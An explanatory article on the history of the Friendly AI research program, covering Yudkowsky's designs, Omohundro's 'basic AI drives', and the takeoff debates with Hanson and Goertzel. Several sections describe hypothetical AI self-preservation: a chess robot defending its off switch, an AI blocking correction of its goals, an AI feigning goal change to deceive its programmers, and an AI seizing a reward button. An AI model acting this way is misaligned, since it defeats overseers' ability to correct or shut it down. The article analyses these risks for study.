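# Friendly AI: the research program, its early designs, and its relation to AI ethics and AI alignment

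## What "Friendly AI" meant and who proposed it

Friendly AI is the problem of building an artificial intelligence that benefits human beings and continues to do so after it becomes far more capable than they are. The American writer and AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term, and from 2001 the nonprofit he had founded, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, used it for its main line of research. The capital F marks the technical sense. A Friendly AI's actions must leave people better off, but it need not be warm or pleasant.

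In 2001, Friendly AI concerned machines that did not exist. No program could make broad plans of its own and carry them out in the world, so the early writings contain definitions, designs and arguments but no experiments. Several questions from these writings have since become part of AI alignment, the research on how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend or ought to intend.

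### The institute and its founder's change of mind

Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000 with funding from Brian and Sabine Atkins, and it was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. It first aimed to bring AI about sooner by building a seed AI, a program that studies and improves its own design, then uses the improved design to look for further improvements. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) pointed to one forerunner, Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. Eurisko consisted largely of rules of thumb written as short pieces of code. Some of these rules spliced and altered other rules, including the ones that did the altering. Many of the altered rules crashed, and Eurisko discarded them. It had no general intelligence and never came close to redesigning itself as a whole. A seed AI was supposed to do that repeatedly until it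 reached superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond the human level.

At first, Yudkowsky saw no separate problem of making such a machine good. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an essay on what goal a Friendly AI should have, Yudkowsky (2004) recalled a philosophical blunder he had made at sixteen about how morality works. It led him to think he need only create a powerful self-improving machine and "wave it cheerily on its way". He wrote that the difficulty he was overlooking was so uncomfortable that he did not admit it existed until he was twenty.

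In a 2001 footnote that helps identify the blunder, Yudkowsky describes his move "from objective morality to Friendliness". By objective morality he meant moral statements that could be proved as facts without assuming any other moral statement. He also wanted the proof to motivate any mind that followed it, even one that started with no preferences. He wrote that people want "a Meaning of Life that can be explained to a rock". Someone who believes such a proof exists has little reason to worry about a machine's values, because a clever enough machine would find the proof and act on it, so the designer would only have to make the machine clever. By 2001 Yudkowsky had stopped relying on such a proof. He said he would still take an objective morality if he could get one, but the design had to work without it.

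The design changed, but the institute still meant to build a seed AI, and Yudkowsky gave reasons not to delay. He argued that more computing power makes it easier to build an AI, because brute force can substitute for understanding, but does not obviously make a Friendly AI easier to build. Waiting therefore favors whoever understands least. He also expected a Friendly AI to help with the other dangers he worried about, above all nanotechnology, which means building devices at the scale of molecules. And he thought the extra work would be small, with even an all-out project spending at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on Friendliness as on the rest of the AI. He predicted this from his theory before anyone had built either part.

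The text's history fits this view of safety as one part of building an AI. In January 2001 Yudkowsky put an unfinished section headed "Friendly AI" online, inside a longer document called "Coding a Transhuman AI". The section kept growing, and in May he split the document in two. On 15 June he released the Friendly AI half as version 1.0, by then nearly the length of a book.

### The definition of 2001

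Yudkowsky defined Friendly AI as "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The definition sets no upper limit on how advanced a system can be, so it covers a system that has only just learned to plan and anything that system might later become.

Friendly AI sets no upper limit on the AI's intelligence, so it excludes safety measures that work only while the AI is less intelligent or that depend on it believing something false. A machine that keeps getting smarter will outgrow the first kind and detect the falsehood in the second. Yudkowsky granted that such measures might work very well in the short term, but he expected them to fail utterly in the long term.

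The term "Friendly AI" left the method open. Engineers might try to reproduce the instincts that make people fond of one another, but that would be only one possible method. Yudkowsky wrote that even an AI that always picked the alphabetically first option would be "an excellent and entirely acceptable decision system" if that rule somehow produced Friendly behavior and kept producing it while the AI rewrote itself. He did not think it would. As far as anyone knows, a mind can behave coherently only by modeling the world and predicting the results of its actions, so his book is almost entirely about how the AI works internally, even though it begins by defining Friendliness in terms of outward behavior.

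Yudkowsky's quick summary of Friendliness was "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". He warned that this would make sense to his fellow humans but not to a young AI, because people supply a great deal that the words leave out. His standard illustration is an AI that is asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and converts the whole solar system into computing hardware, killing everyone. People can see that this is unfriendly without a definition, and Yudkowsky guessed that probably at least 95% would agree. He asked that any workable notion of Friendliness converge at least as well as human intuitions do, well enough to tell a Friendly AI from, say, one that values cats. This minimum standard does not settle the questions people dispute.

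Yudkowsky used a parable to show how a Friendly AI might settle disputes about means. On an imaginary planet, two political parties fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents because they value human life, and they disagree only about which side is safer. A perfectly Friendly traffic controller would send cars down whichever side in fact produces fewer crashes, and nobody would have to tell it in advance which side that was. Yudkowsky admitted that he had to invent this dispute because he could not think of any interesting real issue that people argue entirely in factual terms. He thought the AI would need the whole apparatus of human moral argument to deal with disagreements about ends.

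The glossary gives "Friendly AI" three senses: the field of study, an AI built on the field's principles, and an AI that is currently behaving as it should. A carefully designed system can still go wrong, in which case it is Friendly in the second sense but not the third. "UnFriendly" describes any AI built without these principles and does not imply malice.

### Supergoals and subgoals

In the driving parable, both parties value human life for itself, and they value driving on the left or the right only because they expect it to save lives. Yudkowsky calls something an AI values for its own sake a supergoal. A subgoal is something the AI values only because it predicts that the subgoal will lead to a supergoal, perhaps through several steps, as opening the car door leads to driving to work.

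Yudkowsky worked through a small example with numbers. An AI is deciding whether to do A. Doing A scores 23.75 and not doing A scores 8.94, so the AI chooses A, and the amount at stake in the choice is the difference:

23.75 − 8.94 = 14.81

Now suppose that some other event, E, has an 83% chance of leading to A. All else being equal, E becomes a subgoal, and its worth is the worth of A multiplied by that chance:

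0.83 × 14.81 = 12.29

E has no value of its own, so its worth changes if the AI revises a judgment about something further along the chain. In the example, part of A's score depends on a goal called B. If B's value drops to 10, the score for doing A falls to 19, the margin over not doing A shrinks to 10.06, and E is worth only 8.35. In Yudkowsky's design, desirability usually flows backward in this way, from the supergoals through the AI's predictions to the action being considered. With unlimited computing power, the AI could skip subgoals and score each possible action directly by how well it serves the supergoals. Subgoals are stored intermediate results that reduce the computation needed.

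One therefore cannot infer what an AI wants from its actions alone, because its actions also depend on its beliefs. A mind that wants a wet sponge and believes that fire makes sponges wet will set the sponge on fire. If it learns about water, it will act differently but still want a wet sponge. Subgoals often change in this way as the world changes or the AI learns more about it, but the supergoals need not change. Yudkowsky blamed many of the mistakes in speculation about Friendly AI on confusing subgoals with supergoals. He did not claim that people are built this way. He called the human arrangement a "godawful mess", in which it is unclear whether the supergoals would be considered beliefs about right and wrong, emotions, or pleasure and pain.

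### The future the program hoped for

Yudkowsky described what a Friendly AI would do by assuming "volition-based Friendliness", where volition means what a person wants or consents to. The AI should not cause people pain, death or alteration without their consent, and should try to do something about such harms when it sees them happening. It should also try to fulfill people's requests. On this view, death is bad only when the person does not want to die. Letting each individual decide what is good simplifies many moral problems, and he thought volition might turn out to be the only part of Friendliness that mattered. He was not sure, though, and wanted an AI able to handle any moral question a human could.

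Consent is difficult to apply in edge cases. Greg Egan's science fiction novel *Diaspora*, which influenced Yudkowsky a good deal, describes citizens of a software society whose minds nobody may touch without permission. A citizen could go mad and suffer for ages, too damaged to authorize help. Yudkowsky reprinted the passage and added questions in brackets, asking whether the citizen could have foreseen the madness, whether they could have authorized help beforehand, and how to define consent. He treated these questions as fine details. By 2004 he had moved from what individuals want to what humanity would want under idealized conditions, a proposal he named coherent extrapolated volition.

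The larger scenario starts with a single seed AI that improves itself to superintelligence and develops nanotechnology by the fastest route available. It then has, at least potentially, almost absolute physical power over the world. If it is Friendly, it serves as what Yudkowsky called a Transition Guide and sees humanity safely through the Singularity, his term for the creation of intelligence greater than human intelligence. He thought the Guide would probably then build or become a Sysop (old computer slang for "system operator"), a superintelligence that acts as the operating system for all the matter in the solar system. Killing or harming someone without their permission would then be physically impossible, much as violating the conservation of momentum is.

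Yudkowsky wrote that everyone alive would get to choose between moving their mind into a computer, with a six-billionth share of the solar system, and staying on Earth, if only to think it over. He also considered what would happen if people copied themselves so fast that their shares shrank to almost nothing, and suggested that anyone creating a new citizen should have to provide a minimum amount of matter and computing power.

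Yudkowsky had two reasons for proposing a single system instead of the many independent communities in Egan's novel. First, he argued that if every seed AI founded its own community under its own idea of Friendliness, one of them would eventually be an aggressor and take over everyone without strong defenses. Second, perfect defenses would let a ruler create and torture trillions of victims whom nobody outside could reach. A Sysop underneath all the communities would prevent both.

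Most readers will object that nobody should hold such power. Yudkowsky replied that having physical power differs from ordering people about, and that humans evolved a tendency to abuse power which a machine need not share. He said his verdict was strictly contingent on this, even though nobody had yet observed such a mind.

In his terms, the Sysop was a subgoal rather than something programmers would write into the AI. The AI would adopt this subgoal if it predicted that a Sysop would have good results, and would drop it if someone showed that neither of his two dangers was real. He argued that objections to the Sysop were factual in the same way. His examples included that no one entity can be trusted with power and that it is unsafe to put all one's eggs in one basket. But he also listed the objection that imposing any single moral rule on everyone is morally unacceptable, which no discovery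 about the consequences of a Sysop would settle. The division between fixed values and open facts, which worked for the imaginary drivers, is therefore less clear here.

### The three problems of 2004

Three years later, Yudkowsky changed his view of which part of the work was difficult. He divided it into three problems and said how hard he thought each was.

He thought the easiest task in theory was to keep a goal fixed while the AI rewrites itself. A self-improving machine may replace every part of its own program, perhaps many times, and its goal has to survive each replacement unchanged. He called this "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint" but gave no argument for it.

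Choosing a good goal ranked in the middle. Everyone likes to discuss this part, and he compared those who do to would-be revolutionaries who sit in cafés writing constitutions for a government they are in no position to set up. He still thought the choice mattered. A revolution can succeed at everything else and fail at being nice, and he wrote that most successful revolutions do. But until someone has solved the technical problems, what the designer of a superintelligence wants won't affect what happens.

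For Yudkowsky, "the hard part" is finding a framework in which the goal means what its designers think it means. An AI whose fixed aim is a reward button that users press when the AI pleases them may go on to fill the solar system with ever larger computer representations of the total reward. An AI trained to make humans smile may end up with a goal that tiny smiley faces satisfy just as well, and tile the solar system with those. In both cases the designers intended no harm and the AI kept its goal, but that goal was never the one they had in mind. Skill at keeping goals fixed makes this worse because it makes the mistake permanent. Yudkowsky's list of ways to wipe out the human species therefore includes having a theory good enough to preserve a goal through endless self-improvement, but not understanding goals well enough to pick one that does what its designers expect.

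### Main texts, 2001 to 2011

Yudkowsky wrote the program's main texts of its first decade:

- 2001: *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, on how to build a self-improving AI; the other half of the document he split in May of that year.
- 15 June 2001: *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, which came out together with the institute's *Guidelines on Friendly AI*, a set of recommendations for developers.
- May 2004: *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, on what the goal of a Friendly AI should be.
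- 2008: "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the Oxford University Press volume that Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković edited.
- August 2011: "Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI", a paper for the fourth conference on Artificial General Intelligence, in Mountain View, California.

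## Why the program put safety in the AI's goals

People usually make a dangerous machine safe with external controls, such as a fence, a careful operator and an off switch. The Singularity Institute expected all of these to fail against a superintelligence, so it wanted programmers to get an AI's goals right before it became superintelligent. This conclusion rests on claims about how much minds can differ, which actions would serve nearly any goal, and how quickly a self-improving machine might gain power. The claim about speed drew the best-known criticism.

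### Minds unlike human minds

In a draft of his 2008 chapter on AI and global risk, Yudkowsky (2006) used some genetics to explain why people find other kinds of mind hard to imagine. Suppose an instinct needs ten genes working together, and half the population has each gene. The chance that one individual has all ten is

(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1024

Natural selection only weakly favors an instinct that works in one individual in a thousand. Complex machinery therefore has to spread piece by piece, each part becoming common before the next one is useful, until the whole species has it. Humans in every known culture feel joy, anger and fear, and show them with the same facial expressions.

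Since other people share this machinery, we can predict them by imagining ourselves in their place. Yudkowsky thought we do the same with machines without noticing. He cited an experiment by Barrett and Keil. Their subjects firmly agreed that God can be in many places at once, but retold stories about God as if he were in one place doing one thing at a time. A separate group heard the same stories about "Uncomp", a superintelligent computer with sensors on every square centimeter of the earth, and made the same mistake to a lesser degree.

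The range of possible AI designs is far wider than the range of human minds. Yudkowsky wrote that two AIs might have less in common with each other than a person has with a petunia. We can therefore predict very little about what a machine will do from the fact that it is intelligent. People will choose the design of the first powerful AI, so it need not be a random draw from all possible minds. Yudkowsky's point was that they have to choose well, because an AI won't have good goals just because it is intelligent.

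The 2001 book applies this to the robot rebellions of science fiction. Yudkowsky counted selfishness as an evolved trait. Animals that fed and defended themselves left more descendants than animals that did not, and retaliating made them less attractive targets. A program did not evolve this way, so an AI need not resent its makers or want revenge on them. But humans also evolved to love their children and care about their friends, and a machine will not acquire such kindness merely by becoming more intelligent. Yudkowsky urged readers not to look for reasons why an arbitrary powerful optimizer would turn out nice. Many biologists before the 1960s had looked for similar reasons to expect kind results from natural selection, and they were disappointed.

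### What almost any goal gives a machine reason to do

A machine with no instinct for self-preservation may still protect itself because doing so is useful. The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the standard version of this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He described several "drives", his term for tendencies that a sufficiently advanced AI will have unless its designers explicitly counteract them. In a short talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he used the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess.

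Omohundro's argument starts from the economists' idea of a utility function, which gives every outcome a number for how desirable it is. An agent can then score an action by adding up the value of each outcome it might lead to, weighted by probability:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here EU(a) is the expected utility of action a, P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the agent takes that action, and U(o) is the value of that outcome. A theorem in economics shows that an agent must behave as if it maximizes some sum of this kind, or else it can be made to lose resources and get nothing it values in return. In Omohundro's example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will keep paying to travel in a circle. Competitors in markets and in nature exploit only the flaws they find, but a self-improving AI can search for all of its own. Omohundro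 expected it to remove any flaw that didn't take too many resources to fix.

The chess robot will therefore try to improve its own software, because a better algorithm helps in every future game, and it will try to overcome any barrier to doing so. It will also try to keep its goal, since a future version that preferred checkers would play less chess. Omohundro allowed three unusual exceptions in which an AI might change its utility function. The function might refer to itself in a way that makes rewriting it score well. Storing the function might take up so much space that the AI benefits from deleting unused parts. Or the AI might deliberately make itself value retaliation and show this to its enemies as a deterrent.

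A made-up calculation shows why the robot would resist the off switch. Suppose it expects to win 1,000 more games if it keeps running and none if someone unplugs it, and it thinks there is a 1% chance that someone will. Protecting the plug is then worth

0.01 × 1,000 = 10 games

The robot will protect the plug if doing so means giving up fewer than ten wins. Its owner's wishes don't affect the decision because they aren't part of its goal. The robot will decide the same way whether to take space, energy and matter from whoever has them now, since these help with almost any goal.

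In the 2001 book's terms, all of these are subgoals. The robot preserves itself only as a means to chess, and would switch itself off if that somehow led to more chess. But deleting the self-preservation subgoal will not get rid of it, because the robot will derive it again from its chess goal.

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018) rejected the argument, treating it as a claim about existing kinds of AI. Omohundro did say that every architecture was subject to the same pressures, but he expected the behavior only in sufficiently powerful systems. A more serious difficulty is that the theorem only requires an agent to be consistent, whatever it values, so a perfectly consistent machine could place great value on letting people switch it off. The chess robot is dangerous because Omohundro gave it only a goal about chess, which is why he concluded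 that designers must build human values in.

### Fast self-improvement and outside controls

In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues trace the idea behind the seed AI to I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that self-improving machines would quickly far surpass human intelligence, in what he called an intelligence explosion.

In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky compared an AI's self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by slowly stacking layers of uranium and graphite. The reaction depended on k, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. A reaction dies out if k is below 1, but once k passes 1 it grows by itself at the speed of neutrons, however long the pile took to build. Yudkowsky suggested that self-improvement might have a similar threshold, with a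 huge difference between an improvement that leads to 0.9994 further improvements on average and one that leads to 1.0006.

The sums bear him out. If k is 0.9994, one improvement leads to a limited number in total, counting itself:

1 / (1 − 0.9994) ≈ 1,667

If k stays at 1.0006, the expected total has no limit. But if an AI finds the easy improvements first, each later one will be harder to get, k will fall, and the explosion may die out. The comparison with the reactor shows that a slow approach can end in a sudden jump, but not that AI has such a threshold or where it would be.

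Yudkowsky also saw no physical obstacle to a brain that ran a million times as fast as a human one. It would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds and a thousand years of thinking in about eight and a half hours, so its overseers could hardly keep up with it, let alone outwit it.

He therefore ruled out any safety method that depends on the programmers being able to watch, rewrite or threaten the AI against its will. He also ruled out relying on a reward button, because a smarter machine could take it from them. He did not object to extra precautions, but thought none would make a machine safe if it aimed to do harm.

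People often told Yudkowsky that putting safety in an AI's goals was hopeless because an AI able to rewrite its own code could simply remove them. He replied that an AI able to change its goals would not necessarily want to. He would not knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently prefers that people not die. Omohundro's point about chess and checkers is the same, and the research program depended on it being true. An AI that tends to preserve its goals would keep a good goal, but it would also be hard to correct if its goal were bad. If the tendency is strong, programmers have to get the goal right before the AI can defend it.

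### The table of "conservative" assumptions

The program did not need all of these claims to be likely. In 2001 Yudkowsky pointed out that caution means different things to different people. Someone forecasting the income from a toll bridge should cautiously assume that half as many drivers will come as expected. The engineer should assume ten times as many, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. He set out the corresponding assumptions about AI in a table, which in simplified form reads:

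| Question | Cautious forecaster | Cautious designer of Friendly AI |
|---|---|---|
| How does the AI improve? | Slowly, with human help or real-world trials | Rapidly and by itself, with no human input during the changes |
| When can it start? | Near human-level intelligence | Before it has general intelligence |
| How long does takeoff last? | Months or years to pass the human level | Hours or weeks to superintelligence |
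| What must Friendliness survive? | Minor changes in the AI's mind | Drastic changes |
| Does the AI need people? | Yes, whatever its goals | No, because it has its own nanotechnology |
| Can people fix mistakes? | Yes, someone can pull the plug | Only if the first version makes no unrecoverable error |

A second table adds the assumptions that the hardware is faulty, that the AI could probably hide unFriendly thoughts, that one bad AI among millions can do severe damage, and that the programmers have made fundamental philosophical errors. Under these assumptions, the programmers will get something important wrong but must avoid any mistake that nobody can undo, so the AI itself has to help correct their mistakes.

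Yudkowsky prepared for the worst because a design meant for easy conditions may fail in harder ones, just as a bridge built for minivans may not hold a tank. An AI that stays Friendly when it has nanotechnology, however, will probably stay Friendly when it runs the traffic lights. He admitted that overly harsh assumptions can make the problem impossible, for instance if the system starts out too stupid for any training to last.

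The bridge comparison has another weakness, because a slow takeoff may bring dangers that a fast one doesn't. If near-human AIs are around for twenty years, people have that long to misuse them, and a plan made for one decisive week may not help. Yudkowsky partly accepted this in the 2008 chapter, writing that he would demand a plan that could handle an AI that stayed near the human level for years where slow improvement was the more cautious assumption.

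He also offered some arithmetic about the stakes. A traffic-control AI is responsible for a few million drivers and pedestrians, while an AI with nanotechnology could affect billions of people. He concluded that, on a strict calculation, a 0.1% chance of the powerful AI should count as much as the certainty of the traffic AI. With a world population of six billion, roughly that of 2001, this gives

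0.001 × 6,000,000,000 = 6,000,000 people

Yudkowsky's multiplication is right, but his 0.1% was an illustration, not an estimate. With a chance of one in a million, the result falls to 6,000 people and the traffic lights matter more. The calculation also counts everyone the AI could affect, but a designer needs to know how many of them a precaution would save. If nothing we can do today would make a superintelligence safer, preparing for one saves nobody. Yudkowsky also put "humanity's entire future" at stake alongside the billions of lives. If we count that too, the stakes become so large that the AI matters more than the traffic lights at almost any probability above zero.

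Yudkowsky said he was not a strictly arithmetical utilitarian, and he concluded only that planners should consider the stakes as well as the probabilities. He did not need to argue from a small probability, because he thought a very fast takeoff was the most likely outcome.

### Two ways to fail

Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", distinguishes two ways programmers might get an AI's goals wrong. In a technical failure, the AI does not work the way its builders think it does. In a philosophical failure, they build what they meant to build, but it was the wrong thing to want. Yudkowsky called the border between the two thin, and an attempt can fail in both ways.

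His example of philosophical failure is a programmer who gives an AI the goal of bringing about communism, libertarianism, or some other favorite political system. The programmer expects that system to make people happy, a prediction that a good AI could test. But the programmer has turned the political system from a subgoal into a supergoal, so this AI will keep pursuing it even when everyone is miserable.

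Yudkowsky illustrated technical failure with a famous story about the US Army, though he warned that it may not be true. Researchers took 100 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 100 of empty forest, and trained a neural network on half of each. It then classified the remaining 100 photographs perfectly, but the Pentagon's own tests found that it did no better than chance. All the tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and all the forest ones on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather. The story shows why Yudkowsky did not trust testing. The photographs held back to check the network had the same flaw as those used to train it. Similarly, an AI might behave well in every test while it is weak, then face a very different situation once it is powerful.

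Yudkowsky's main target was a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to train machines to recognize human happiness and then make it their basic motive. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) objected that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework that separates a machine's motives from its means, with one particular kind of neural network. Yudkowsky answered that Hibbard had produced no algorithm that avoids the problem. Both points are fair. The tank story is about one kind of program, but choosing a broader framework doesn't show that a machine will learn the right thing.

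A version of the chapter appeared as Yudkowsky's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2012), with a reply by the philosopher Colin Allen. Allen agreed with the warnings but thought them about as useful as telling a stockbroker to buy low and sell high. He objected that Yudkowsky had skipped ahead to superhumanly intelligent AI without explaining how it got there. Engineers modify existing designs and test them repeatedly, he wrote, and the risks will depend on which designs they start from. For example, a superhuman AI developed from self-driving cars may go wrong differently from one developed from military robots.

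### Hanson's doubts about a single fast winner

The economist Robin Hanson pressed the same question in a long debate with Yudkowsky on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" is their word for an AI that improves itself very quickly.

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. The company plans to keep its best tools secret, use them to make better ones, and repeat this until it can take over most of the world's industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. Tools have always helped people make better tools, but the resulting bursts of progress usually run out. By his count, only three in human history were large and lasting enough to substantially change the growth rate of the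 world economy.

Hanson then described Douglas Engelbart, who had nearly tried it. Engelbart understood by 1962 that computers would be unusually good at helping people improve computers. He led a skilled team that worked on this, and in 1968 he showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to an audience of a thousand professionals. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because most tools need a few big insights and thousands of small ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why, if UberTool sounds implausible, we should believe the same story about a small team of AIs.

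Hanson also listed conditions that determine how far the winner of a race gets ahead. The gap grows when quality depends on a few crucial choices and when earlier wins make later ones easier. It shrinks when competitors need each other's products or can copy each other's work. He thought information had leaked much more easily during the spread of farming and industry than in earlier transitions, and he saw this as a good sign for the future.

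Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list, once Hanson had reworded a sentence, and added several of his own, including "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes part of what produces the next output. He thought this helped explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not, and later wrote a post titled "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive". Engelbart's team had better and better tools, but the people using them had the same brains as before, while an AI could improve the part that does the thinking. Hanson wrote that he didn't see that AIs had "more cumulative advantage than human tool teams".

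Engelbart's career is good evidence that having the right idea early, with a good team and a head start, is not enough to take over the world. It is weaker evidence about machines that redesign themselves, since he never had one. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether progress in AI depends on a few deep insights that one project could find, or on many small ones that no project could find alone. Neither had a way to measure this. Yudkowsky returned to the subject in a 2013 technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, and presented it as an open problem.

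Hanson expected the first human-level AIs to be copies of human brains running on computers, but progress in machine learning has since made that look less likely. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano is now the main defender of a gradual takeoff, though he gives a fast one about a one-in-three chance. He calls a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown. Yudkowsky instead expected growth to stay at around 5% a year until a machine killed everyone.

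### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Ben Goertzel had more sympathy for the Singularity Institute (SIAI) than most critics did. He had held the title of Director of Research there, and in 2008 the institute had helped fund OpenCog, his project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to handle a wide range of tasks as people do. In October 2010, in an essay that IEET carried, he rejected what he called "SIAI's Scary Idea", the claim that building advanced AGI without a proof of its safety would very probably kill everyone. Some of the institute's admirers had told him that, for this reason, they hoped his project would fail.

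Goertzel complained that he could not find a clear argument for the idea anywhere, so he put one together himself. It has four premises:

- A mind picked at random would probably not be friendly to humans.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values might soon have little respect for them.
- A hard takeoff is fairly likely once AGI reaches a certain level, and people could do little to stop it.
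- A hard takeoff from an AI without provably Friendly design would probably produce one that doesn't respect our right to exist.

He found the claim about random minds plausible, though he wondered whether great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other beings. He doubted the other claims. Human values looked robust to him because they have changed many times and taken many forms. He accepted that a hard takeoff was possible, but only after an AGI had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that level to be fairly gradual. He thought nobody could know what a hard takeoff would lead to before experimenting with early AGIs.

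Goertzel also did not think a proof of safety was possible in practice. It would have to rely on our current physics, which may change, and on a precise definition of "Friendliness", which nobody has. He proposed building simple AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and studying how they behave. People could use the results to develop a theory and then decide together whether to go on, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over other technologies. He was more worried about malicious people using early AGIs. He also considered the harm of waiting, since advanced AI might save many of the people who die each day.

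Goertzel was right that showing something is possible does not show that it is likely. Yudkowsky's arguments about caution give good reason to study a hard takeoff, but they do not show that one is likely. Goertzel's description of the fragility problem is less fair. The program's main worry was that programmers would fail to get human values into the machine to begin with, and that risk does not depend on how well those values have survived in humans.

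His experiments also face the problem in the tank story. Yudkowsky wrote in *What I Think, If Not Why*, one of his closing posts in the debate with Hanson, that testing cannot guarantee that an AI has received the intended values. A robot butler may behave well because its role gives it few other options. This limits what the experiments can prove, but they could still expose bad designs, and without them the theorists would have only their own reasoning to go on.

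### The takeoff premise and the AI of 2025 and 2026

The leading AI systems of 2025 and 2026 are large neural networks, not seed AIs of the kind the institute planned. Engineers write the procedure that trains them, and the training sets the billions of numbers that determine what they do. Such a network cannot look through its own program for a clumsy passage and rewrite it. Self-improvement is less direct: a model helps its developers write code and plan experiments, and they use the results to train another model. Training takes time and a great deal of hardware, so this process is hard to complete in a few hours.

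Yudkowsky listed an AI whose thoughts people cannot read as a cautious assumption, and one with readable thoughts as the hopeful alternative. Today's systems fit the cautious assumption, since nobody can yet determine a large network's goals from the numbers inside it.

Developers also release their models one after another, so the public sees many intermediate versions. This is closer to what Hanson and Goertzel expected than to the sudden appearance of a single machine. People have a chance to find mistakes while the models are still weak enough to correct. But the public can't tell from these releases how fast later models will improve, or what developers have not yet released.

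Much now depends on how far AI speeds up AI research, and researchers dispute this. Part of the difficulty is that the share of the work AI does is a poor guide to the speed of the whole. Suppose AI takes over three quarters of the hours in a research project and does them instantly. The remaining quarter takes as long as before, so the project runs four times as fast at most:

1 / (1 − 0.75) = 4

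If the remaining quarter consists of waiting for experiments to finish, even a much cleverer AI may not help. The limit rises if AI can take over that part too, or manage with fewer experiments. A takeoff also needs each round of improvement to make the next one easier. This is Fermi's k again, and counting the tasks AI has taken over does not measure it.

One defender of the fast view said what would count against it. In an exchange with Bryan Caplan that Econlib (2016) published, he said he would be "pretty shocked" if life was still going on as we know it two years after an AI could pass as human under any test that fits into an hour's conversation. He argued that a machine would have to be strictly superhuman to pass. The two years begin only when a machine can pass, so gradual progress before then does not refute his view.

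## The 2001 design: goals an AI treats as possibly wrong

Yudkowsky expected programmers to get some of an AI's goals wrong, so in *Creating Friendly AI* he looked for a kind of goal that an AI would let people correct. He proposed an AI that treats its stated goals as guesses about what it should aim at. He called this external reference semantics and built a larger design around it.

### Content, acquisition and structure

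Yudkowsky divided the work into three problems. Content is the problem of getting an AI to make a particular decision correctly, such as whether to help the mad citizen in Egan's novel who can no longer consent. Acquisition is the problem of building an AI that can learn what is Friendly. Structure is the problem of building an AI that wants to learn it.

He thought only structure was unique to Friendly AI. Content and acquisition resemble work that AI researchers have to do anyway, since any general AI must learn, use and correct beliefs and skills. Acquisition was probably harder than structure in absolute terms, but anyone building an AI clever enough to need Friendliness must first solve the general problem of learning. A cleverer AI will also be better at learning what people value, if its goals lead it to do so.

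Yudkowsky therefore saw little use in lists of rules for AIs. He wrote that theorizing about content was great fun but worse than useless without a theory of the other two problems. He thought a mistake about content was only a small risk if the structure worked, because the AI could find and fix it. The programmers might not even need a formal theory of what is Friendly. They could answer the AI's questions about real and imaginary decisions and about their own reasons, and someone answering on gut instinct might produce the same AI as an expert. He stressed the "might", because an AI that didn't know what to absorb could easily learn the wrong things.

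Structure also looked manageable because it is limited in size. Human genes contain a limited set of instructions for wiring the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, which then encodes a lifetime of memories. Programmers could likewise hope to finish designing an AI's structure even though its content has no end.

Such an AI should be able to recover from unusually deep mistakes. Any AI that learns about the world will drop subgoals that don't work, and a seed AI can also repair its own code. Yudkowsky wanted an AI that could also repair its supergoals, the architecture of its goal system and the philosophy its makers gave it. Ideally, two teams that made different mistakes would end up with the same AI. He conceded that the AI would probably need some correct content to start from, just as a seed AI needs enough working code to begin improving itself.

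### Why an AI with fixed goals resists correction

Suppose an AI has three supergoals, G1, G2 and G3, and its programmers decide that G3 was a mistake. The AI predicts what will happen if it lets them delete G3 and what will happen if it doesn't. It judges both futures by the goals it has now:

- If it blocks the change, its future self will pursue G1, G2 and G3, which fulfills 3 of its 3 current goals.
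- If it permits the change, its future self will pursue only G1 and G2, which fulfills 2 of its 3 current goals.

The AI therefore blocks the change, for the same reason that Omohundro's chess robot will not switch to checkers. The programmers may have excellent reasons for deleting G3, but nothing in the AI's goals makes those reasons relevant. Yudkowsky mentioned an exception in a footnote, where he wrote that changing its goals may be rational for an AI if someone threatens to destroy it otherwise. Pretending to change them would be even more rational if the AI thought the deception would succeed.

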